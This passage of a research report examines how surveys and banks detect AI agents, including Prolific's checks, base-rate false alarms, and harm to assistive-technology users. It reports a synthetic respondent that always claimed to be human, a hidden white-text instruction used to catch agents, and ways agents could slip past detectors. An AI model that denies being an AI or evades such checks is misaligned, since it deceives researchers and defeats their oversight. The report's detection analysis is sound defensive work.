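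Asking about AI use worked surprisingly well. Gemini's agent refused to take the survey in all 90 attempts. When the survey asked participants not to use AI, Claude's agent refused all 30 attempts and Perplexity's finished only seven. Across all versions of the survey, Claude's and Perplexity's agents together finished 63 and disclosed AI use in 61. This disclosure depends on how companies train their agents, and an owner could tell an agent to answer differently.

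### What the answers alone reveal

Researchers have long screened participants by their answers. An attention check, for example, might tell them to select "strongly agree" to show that they are reading. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested a synthetic respondent, software that answers surveys as an invented person, 300 times on each of 20 published checks. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, or about 0.2%. If its errors were independent, a survey containing all 20 checks would catch it about 3% of the time.

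Questions designed to detect software did little better. The respondent declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code. When asked to show whether it was human, it always gave the human answer, unlike the commercial agents that admitted to using AI. However, it named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

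Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human. His results support this where the only check is whether an answer makes sense. They don't show how common non-human respondents are or how well behavioural checks would detect them.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying in a panel, where an agent would also need a credible account history and have to pass checks on its device and its behaviour across many surveys. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. The objection is strong when the participant is invented but much weaker when a verified participant lets an agent answer, because her account already has a credible history and an agent on her laptop uses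 a device the panel recognises.

Patterns across a whole set of answers offer somewhat more evidence than single answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took three surveys from before 2020, when the answers were almost certainly human, and had agents complete them while imitating individual respondents. Existing text detectors score each answer separately, and the best of six in each setting had an average AUC of only 0.61.

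The agents' answers varied less in length than people's, and on one survey agents typically filled in ten fields where people filled in two. A score built from four such patterns raised the average AUC to 0.75. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of people, the score detected 27.7% of agent-completed surveys, and at one that wrongly flagged 1%, it detected 15.5%. The score needs several open-ended questions. Its results varied widely between surveys, and on the shortest one it detected less than 1% of agents at the stricter threshold.

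### Prolific's authenticity checks

Prolific offers researchers two optional checks that rely on behaviour instead. Its LLM check, released in May 2025, looks for signs such as pasting and tab switching, but applies only to free-text questions. Its bot check, released in February 2026, looks for automated behaviour and software environments across all question types. According to Prolific, the bot check combines more than 20 tests, some of which it keeps secret so that people cannot get around them.

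In *Authenticity checks*, Gordon (2026) reports Prolific's own comparison of the bot check with six other methods. He and his colleagues recruited 125 people and had each of five agents complete the same survey 25 times. Four agents used commercial models, and Prolific had built the fifth to avoid detection. The bot check caught every agent run and flagged no people. Pointer tracking caught 94% of the agent runs and wrongly flagged 4% of people. People averaged 85 pointer movements per page, compared with 6 to 10 for most of the agents. Gordon warns that the pointer thresholds probably need adjusting for each survey.

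The check may not achieve the same perfect score when an agent runs in a participant's own browser. Prolific ran the agents itself, and the check works partly by detecting automated environments, so it could have detected the test setup. Claude, for instance, ran through Cursor, a code editor, instead of the Chrome extension that an ordinary participant might install. The human participants also had Prolific's highest approval ratings, so they may have been unusually practised at completing surveys.

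Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify Prolific's claims because the company has not given them access to the checker (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*). An outside team could test it without Prolific revealing its thresholds, by running its own agents and supervised participants through the check and counting the errors.

The published figures for the LLM check are harder to use. Prolific says the check had a precision of 98.7% and a false alarm rate of 0.6% in internal testing. If both figures come from the same test, at least about 30% of the submissions must have involved AI, because a smaller share would not have produced enough correct flags to reach that precision. With the same false alarm rate, precision would be at most about 94% in a study where 8% of participants used AI.

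Prolific gives no detection rate for this check, and the rate can't be calculated from the other two figures alone. Based on those figures, the check would have caught 91% of AI-assisted submissions if they made up a third of the test, but only 46% if they made up half.

Researchers can also combine simpler checks. In a study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues used reCAPTCHA v3, a Google tool that scores visitors' behaviour without giving them a puzzle. They found that 2.7% of participants scored below the threshold, 4.7% tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% included the word "hazelnut", which the researchers had requested in white text that people could not see. The checks mostly caught different people. Only two of the 16 participants caught by the hidden text had low reCAPTCHA scores. A few participants passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

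### How common agent-run responses are

Two preprints give very different estimates of how common AI agents are on survey platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues used Prolific's check on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The check flagged 11 to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on each of the others. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) used different tests on seven platforms, and between 6% and 41% of participants failed them.

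The second preprint's tests also wrongly flagged 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. If the tests wrongly flagged the same share of people online and caught every agent, agents would account for about 4% of responses on the best platform and 40% on the worst. But people who take surveys at home may be less careful than those with a researcher in the room, so some of those responses could come from inattentive humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English.

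Prolific's lower estimate could also be wrong. According to Retraction Watch, Gordon and his colleagues ran three AI chatbots on the survey for comparison. The chatbots outperformed people on nearly all quality measures, while the flagged responses were poor, so Gordon thinks most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. That is a reasonable explanation for the responses the check caught, but the study would have counted any capable agents the check missed as people.

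*Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* accepts a critic's demonstration that response-time patterns were not enough to establish that bots had entered one of its researchers' Prolific datasets. The researchers had earlier suggested this based on those patterns.

### A study of 1,000 participants

Suppose agents complete 50 of 1,000 surveys and people complete the rest. This 5% share is an assumption that lies between the two preprints' estimates for most platforms. The last row uses results from Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, and the other rows use Gordon's.

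| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | People flagged (of 950) | Agent runs left (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Pointer tracking | 94% | 4% | 38 | 3 |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 67 | 2 |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 276 | 0 |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 133 | 34 |
| Patterns across written answers | 27.7% | 5% | 48 | 36 |

If the researcher rejected everyone flagged, the people counted in the fourth column would lose their payment. Visual illusions would remove every agent but also more than a quarter of the genuine participants. Attention checks would reject far more people than agents. If all 50 agents were as capable as Westwood's respondent, almost none would fail a typical check.

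The zeros in the top row are uncertain. That test included 124 people, according to Retraction Watch, and a check that flags none of them could still have a false alarm rate of about 2.4%, which would mean 23 people wrongly flagged in this study. It is harder to put an upper limit on the number of missed agents, because the 125 agent runs in the test came from only five agents. If half of the 50 agent runs in this study came from a product that the check did not recognise, 25 would remain in the data.

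If 80 of the 1,000 participants took help with only some answers and the LLM check wrongly flagged 0.6% of the rest, about six genuine people would risk losing payment. About 7 of the assisted submissions would remain undetected at the 91% detection rate calculated above, and about 44 at the 46% rate.

A few remaining agent-completed responses may barely change an average if they come from participants saving themselves effort, but they matter more if somebody is trying to change the result. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 responses favouring one candidate could have reversed the lead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents each on average.

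A wrongly rejected person can lose more than one payment. Xu and Malkin, for example, accepted only participants with an approval rate above 98%. Someone with 49 approved submissions and one rejection would have a rate of exactly 98% and could not take part.

### Appeals and repeat identity checks

Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, a help page for participants, explains that a flag is a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision. A flagged participant gets a warning. If the researcher rejects her submission, she can ask the researcher to reconsider and then use Prolific's dispute process. Repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies, which the support team cannot lift or shorten. Prolific says a person conducts a "deep manual review" before it puts an account on hold because of these flags.

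Treating repeated flags as more serious makes sense if false alarms fall on people at random. But someone who habitually writes her answers in another program may trigger the LLM check in study after study. She can also say little in her defence, because Prolific does not tell participants exactly which behaviour led to a flag, and the finished text will look the same whether she or a chatbot wrote it.

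A panel could ask a suspected participant for another video selfie, but the account's owner will pass whether she answered the survey herself or let an agent do it. Suppose her agent starts a survey at nine o'clock and the panel asks for a selfie at ten past. She takes the selfie, and the agent continues the survey. The check shows that she was available at ten past nine, but not who chose the answers before or after. A selfie taken during an appeal the next day is even weaker evidence of who answered the survey.

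Repeat checks are more useful against accounts that have been transferred to someone else. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people have bought and sold MTurk worker identification numbers on Facebook. A buyer would fail a new selfie check unless the seller helped. Unannounced checks would also make it harder for one person to run agents in many studies at once, because that person would have to be available to respond to each check.

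Researchers can only find out who is answering a survey by observing it being answered. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recordings as a last resort, though these invade participants' privacy and people can still get around them. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions in which participants answer aloud, which they consider the strongest form of verification. However, these sessions require a researcher's time for every participant, which removes much of the reason for using an online panel.

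## How often real owners are wrongly flagged

Several detectors in the 2026 experiments flagged no real people, but their test sets each held fewer than 200 human sessions. A bank with a million logins a week could still flag thousands of its customers with one of these detectors. The number would depend on the detector's false alarm rate, how often it checked each session, and whether the bank's customers used their computers the way the people in the test did.

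### When agents are rare

Suppose a bank has a million sessions a week and agents run 1% of them. Its detector catches 99% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 9,900 of the 10,000 agent sessions and 9,900 of the 990,000 human sessions, so half of its flags are wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of agent sessions.

| Sessions run by agents | Agent sessions flagged | Human sessions flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
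|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |

If $p$ is the share of sessions run by agents, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)F}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

The number of people flagged barely changes across the three rows because people run most of the sessions in each. For the bank in the last row, catching every agent would add only ten correct flags, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 4,995 wrong ones. The bank would need a false alarm rate of about 0.011% for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

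The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's error rate alone, without considering how rare its target is. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models built to find malicious computer commands, which produced many more false alarms than expected. The researchers later traced the excess to the rarity of real attacks. They preferred to have analysts sift through the extra alarms rather than risk missing an attack.

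That is a sensible choice when a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. It suits a bank less well, because an analyst often can't tell from a session log whether the customer or her agent clicked the button, so somebody would have to ask the customer.

The bank also doesn't know what share of its sessions are run by agents, and counting flags won't reveal a small share. In the last row of the table, the detector flags 10,980 sessions in total. With a false alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, it would flag 11,000 sessions even if there were no agents. To tell these cases apart, the bank would need to know its false alarm rate far more precisely than any of the university experiments could measure.

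### Sixty checks in an hour

These figures assume one decision per session, but continuous authentication makes many. Suppose the bank checks once a minute for an hour, and each check wrongly flags 0.1% of people. If the errors are independent, the chance that a human session raises at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{60} \approx 5.8\%$$

A customer with one such session a week would have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole session at 0.1%, the bank would need a rate of about 0.0017% per check.

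In practice, the checks aren't independent. The same person uses the same equipment throughout the hour, and a customer who navigates by keyboard in the first minute will probably still do so in the last. Successive checks may also share data, for example if each covers the previous five minutes or the detector keeps a running score.

Suppose instead that all the errors fall on 1% of customers, and that each check flags those customers 10% of the time. The average is still 0.1% per check. Only about 1% of human sessions now raise an alarm, but those sessions belong to the same customers, who get an alarm almost every time they log in. The uneven errors in the typing tests suggest that real detectors fall between these two cases.

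One way to reduce false flags is to wait for two alarms in a row. If errors are independent, this cuts the share of human sessions flagged from 5.8% to about 0.006%. But a customer whom each check flags 10% of the time still has about a 42% chance of two consecutive alarms in an hour.

### What a perfect score can exclude

If a detector's true false alarm rate is $f$, the chance that it makes no mistakes on $n$ independent human sessions is $(1-f)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

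$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of that size would produce at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time.

FP-Agent made no mistakes on about 109 human test runs, so the upper bound on its false-flag rate is roughly 2.7%. The Munich classifiers labelled none of about 154 people in each test set as agents, so their upper bound is 1.9%. The true rates may be much lower, but these tests can't rule out rates as high as these bounds. At 2.7%, the bank where agents run 1% of sessions would flag about 26,700 human sessions along with 9,900 agent sessions, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong.

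Even these bounds are too favourable for FP-Agent, because its test runs weren't independent. Wang and colleagues asked each of their 56 students to do every task three times. If a student's habits confuse the classifier in one run, they will probably confuse it in the next, so two runs by one student say less than single runs by two students. A standard correction replaces $n$ with an effective number of sessions:

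$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per person and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The 109 test runs average about two per student. If $\rho$ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 73 independent runs, and the bound would rise to 4.1%. If $\rho$ were 1, the bound would be 5.5%. Some students probably appear in both the training data and the test. This kind of correction cannot account for that overlap, so the false-flag rate for new people remains largely unmeasured.

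Testing the same data repeatedly can also make a miss rate look better than the evidence supports. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* reports 22,990 predictions without a missed agent and calculates a detection rate of at least 99.984%. But those predictions came from only 2,299 sessions, each tested ten times with classifiers trained on different splits of the data. Counting each session once would make the margin of uncertainty about ten times as wide, without accounting for sessions that were also in the training data.

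A researcher would need to test about 3,000 people without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. The researcher would need about 27,000, also without a false alarm, to show that it is below 0.011%, the rate the bank needed when agents ran 0.1% of sessions. No university could easily recruit that many people, but a large bank could come close by inviting customers to take part and confirming with each one afterwards that no agent was involved.

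The bound also applies only to people like those who took the test. Suppose 1% of customers use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, and a detector flags all of them. A random sample of 109 customers would have a one-in-three chance of including no screen reader users, and the detector could then score perfectly.

### People whose ordinary use resembles software

Many people use a website without producing the steady pointer movement and typing that marked the students as human. The table lists some ordinary ways of using a computer and the agent traces they could be mistaken for. The matches are inferences from how each method works.

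| Ordinary use | What a website may record | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader and keyboard | Buttons activated with no pointer path | An agent's click |
| Voice control | A whole sentence entered at once | An agent filling a field directly |
| Switch control | Actions at regular intervals | An agent waiting for its model |
| Password manager, autofill or paste | Text without individual keystrokes | Direct filling or pasting |
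| Remote desktop | Another machine's screen, fonts and network | A cloud agent |
| New laptop or phone | An unfamiliar browser fingerprint | A cloud agent or a thief |

Switch control may come closest to automation. The computer highlights parts of the screen in turn, and a person with very limited movement presses a button or similar device to choose one. *MotorEase* (2024), a study of accessibility in mobile apps, describes this as "semi-automated" input. If the highlight moves on a timer, the timer largely determines the gaps between her actions.

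A tremor, by contrast, adds irregular pointer movement. The seven agents in the FP-Agent experiment did not produce such movement, so a detector trained on similar agents would probably accept it as human. A check against the owner's profile might still flag her, especially if the tremor is worse on some days. An owner who switches from touch to voice commands when her hands are tired would also depart from her profile, even though she is still the operator.

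The way a detector handles missing measurements can also lead it to wrongly flag real owners. Wang and colleagues gave a behavioural feature the value −1 whenever they couldn't calculate it. An agent that jumps straight to a button leaves no mouse path with a curvature to measure, and neither does a blind customer who doesn't use a mouse. Both could therefore get the same −1 for the features that separated agents from students most clearly.

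The Munich classifiers received explicit markers for sessions without pointer, scroll or keyboard events. About a third of the simulated bots in their training data produced none of these events. A screen reader may intercept the keys its user presses to move around a page, so a customer who listens to her bank statement could also have a session with no recorded events.

The Munich data could not have corrected this, because the human sessions came from people who solved visual CAPTCHAs with a mouse. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web standards body W3C, explains that screen readers can't interpret such images. The task used to collect human behaviour therefore excluded many of the people the classifier was most likely to misjudge.

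#### What is known about their error rates

No published test of agent detection appears to include a separate false alarm rate for people with motor impairments or for people who use screen readers, voice control, switch control, remote desktops or password managers. Xu and Malkin's survey shows that pasting is common, but not how often a detector wrongly flags people who paste.

The closest evidence concerns Google's reCAPTCHA, whose "I'm not a robot" checkbox collects data including pointer movement, keyboard navigation, cookies and installed plugins. W3C wrote in 2021 that people had widely observed the checkbox failing for keyboard users, who then got a visual puzzle instead. But in W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page, the checkbox generally worked, although private browsing or blocked cookies could bring the puzzle back. This evidence is five years old and includes no error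 rates.

Friendly Captcha's *reCAPTCHA Accessibility* claims that screen readers, switch controls, eye tracking and voice navigation look anomalous to the newer version of reCAPTCHA, which shows no checkbox. The claim is plausible given what that version measures, but Friendly Captcha sells a competing product and benefits if readers believe it. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) also lists screen readers and companies' proxy servers among the things that have changed the patterns websites associate with people. Cloudflare sells bot detection, so it has less reason to exaggerate this difficulty.

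A bank could measure the rates by having people do ordinary banking tasks with their own equipment, but it would need more participants than usability studies typically recruit. If the detector flagged none of 30 screen reader users, the upper bound on their false flag rate would still be 10%. Lowering it to 1% would take 300 users with none flagged.

#### Why a simple exemption is difficult

To exempt assistive technology, a website must first recognise it. According to BOIA's *Analytics Tools Can't Track Screen Readers*, a browser can't tell whether a separate screen reader program is running, so it can't report this to a website. Some assistive tools are browser extensions, which a website can detect. *Broken Access* (2026) confirmed this for the ChromeVox screen reader, but presented it as a threat because an attacker could use the same method to target blind people.

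Screen reader users differ in how comfortable they are with websites detecting their software. In a survey that BOIA cites, 39.2% of regular users said they would be very comfortable with it, 23.3% said somewhat comfortable, and more than a third chose neither answer. W3C says disabled people and their organisations usually oppose schemes in which only disabled users would register for different treatment, because of privacy risks and stigma.

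An exemption could also help agents avoid detection. If a bank stopped checking any session that reported ChromeVox, an agent's developer could install ChromeVox. A bank would do better not to treat a missing pointer path as sufficient evidence of software in anyone's session, though it would then miss some agents.

### What each response costs the owner

Since some false alarms are unavoidable, the harm they do depends heavily on what the service does after a flag. Silently logging a flag doesn't affect the owner at the time, but it may harm her later if the bank adds up old flags and acts on the total, as Prolific does with repeated flags. She will have had no chance to correct the earlier mistakes because she didn't know about them.

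A confirmation request costs a little time. W3C cites a Cloudflare estimate that an average CAPTCHA takes 32 seconds. If confirming a payment took as long, the 9,900 wrong flags in the bank's week would cost its customers 88 hours between them, or about half a minute each. W3C expects that people with disabilities typically need longer, and some can't complete certain requests at all:

- A voice call doesn't work for many deaf people, while a text message excludes customers who have no accessible device for reading it.
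- A call that asks the user to press a key can defeat a blind smartphone user. She has to find the key by listening to her phone's synthetic voice while the caller's message plays over it.
- Guidance from the New Zealand Government points out that a choice between a picture puzzle and an audio puzzle still shuts out people who are deaf-blind.

W3C advises letting users choose among several methods. The content of the request also matters. A customer who uses a screen reader can easily confirm whether she meant to pay the electricity company £80, if the message is accessible. A puzzle meant to prove she is human tests her sight or hearing, and doesn't show whether she intended the payment.

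The harm from a delay varies widely. A customer may never notice if the bank holds a transfer between her own accounts for an hour, but she could owe a late fee if it holds her rent until the next working day. W3C describes how Twitter, when it noticed suspicious activity, would hold a user's posts until she had completed both a reCAPTCHA challenge and a phone call. If a delay ends only when the user passes a test, anyone who can't pass it is locked out.

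Lockouts do the most harm, because a wrongly flagged owner loses access to everything in the account, including tasks that carry no risk. If agents operated 0.1% of sessions, the bank in the example would lock out about ten people for every agent it stopped. W3C reports a comparable problem with reCAPTCHA, which sometimes replaced its audio puzzle with a message about automated queries, leaving people who depended on audio "suddenly and seemingly capriciously locked out". Regaining access may require solving another puzzle of the same kind. *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (accessibilite.public.lu, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of screen reader users in which CAPTCHAs were still the biggest accessibility problem on the web.

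A service can at least avoid repeatedly giving the same person the same test. Under Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare supports, a browser that passes a challenge receives cryptographic tokens and can use one instead of taking another challenge. The site can't link a token to an earlier visit. The tokens would help a customer whose habits trigger an alarm every week, but they are tied to her browser rather than to her, so an agent in that browser could probably use them too.

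Other ways of proving that a visitor is legitimate wrongly refuse new groups of people. Cloudflare warns that requiring proof of an approved device would exclude people with older devices, and that requiring an Apple or Google account would exclude users of less common platforms.

### What the law asks of automated blocking

Several laws protect a wrongly flagged customer, though none was written for this situation. *Bot detection and compliance* (2026), published by Prosopo, a company that sells bot detection, lists three that are relevant in Europe: Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the EU AI Act and accessibility law.

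Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, she can still ask for human review and contest the result. A lockout that keeps a customer from her money for several days seems much more likely to count as significant than one extra confirmation. Courts would have to decide the cases in between.

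Prosopo argues that giving a readable reason for every block is directly relevant to these laws, and advertises that its own product does this. Such a reason would help a customer contest a mistake. If the bank told her it had blocked her because her pointer never moved, she could reply that she doesn't use one. But agent developers could also learn from the same explanation how to avoid being blocked.

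The GDPR also requires a lawful basis for collecting the behavioural data. CookieYes, which sells privacy compliance software, says that consent is usually hard to rely on for security checks that must run before a visitor can use the site. A company that relies on legitimate interests instead must show that it has a specific and genuine purpose, that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve it, and that the effect on users doesn't outweigh that purpose. CookieYes distinguishes a brief check of an internet address from a lasting device fingerprint combined with continuous analysis of behaviour. A bank that already confirms every payment to a new recipient might struggle to justify also recording pointer movements on every page.

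Accessibility rules apply mainly to the test that follows a flag. Regulations in many places back W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which allow a CAPTCHA if the page has a text description identifying it and its purpose, and if the site offers versions for different senses, such as an audio puzzle and a visual one. The rest of the page must still meet the guidelines.

Rules on biometrics might apply to the detector. W3C explains that a system relying on a single biometric identifier doesn't satisfy the European public procurement standard EN 301 549 or the US rules under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, because some people lack the characteristic it measures. W3C is discussing fingerprints and faces, and a private bank may fall outside procurement rules altogether. But the same reasoning applies to typing rhythm, because a customer who dictates has none to compare. A service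 that recognises owners this way would need to offer her another method.
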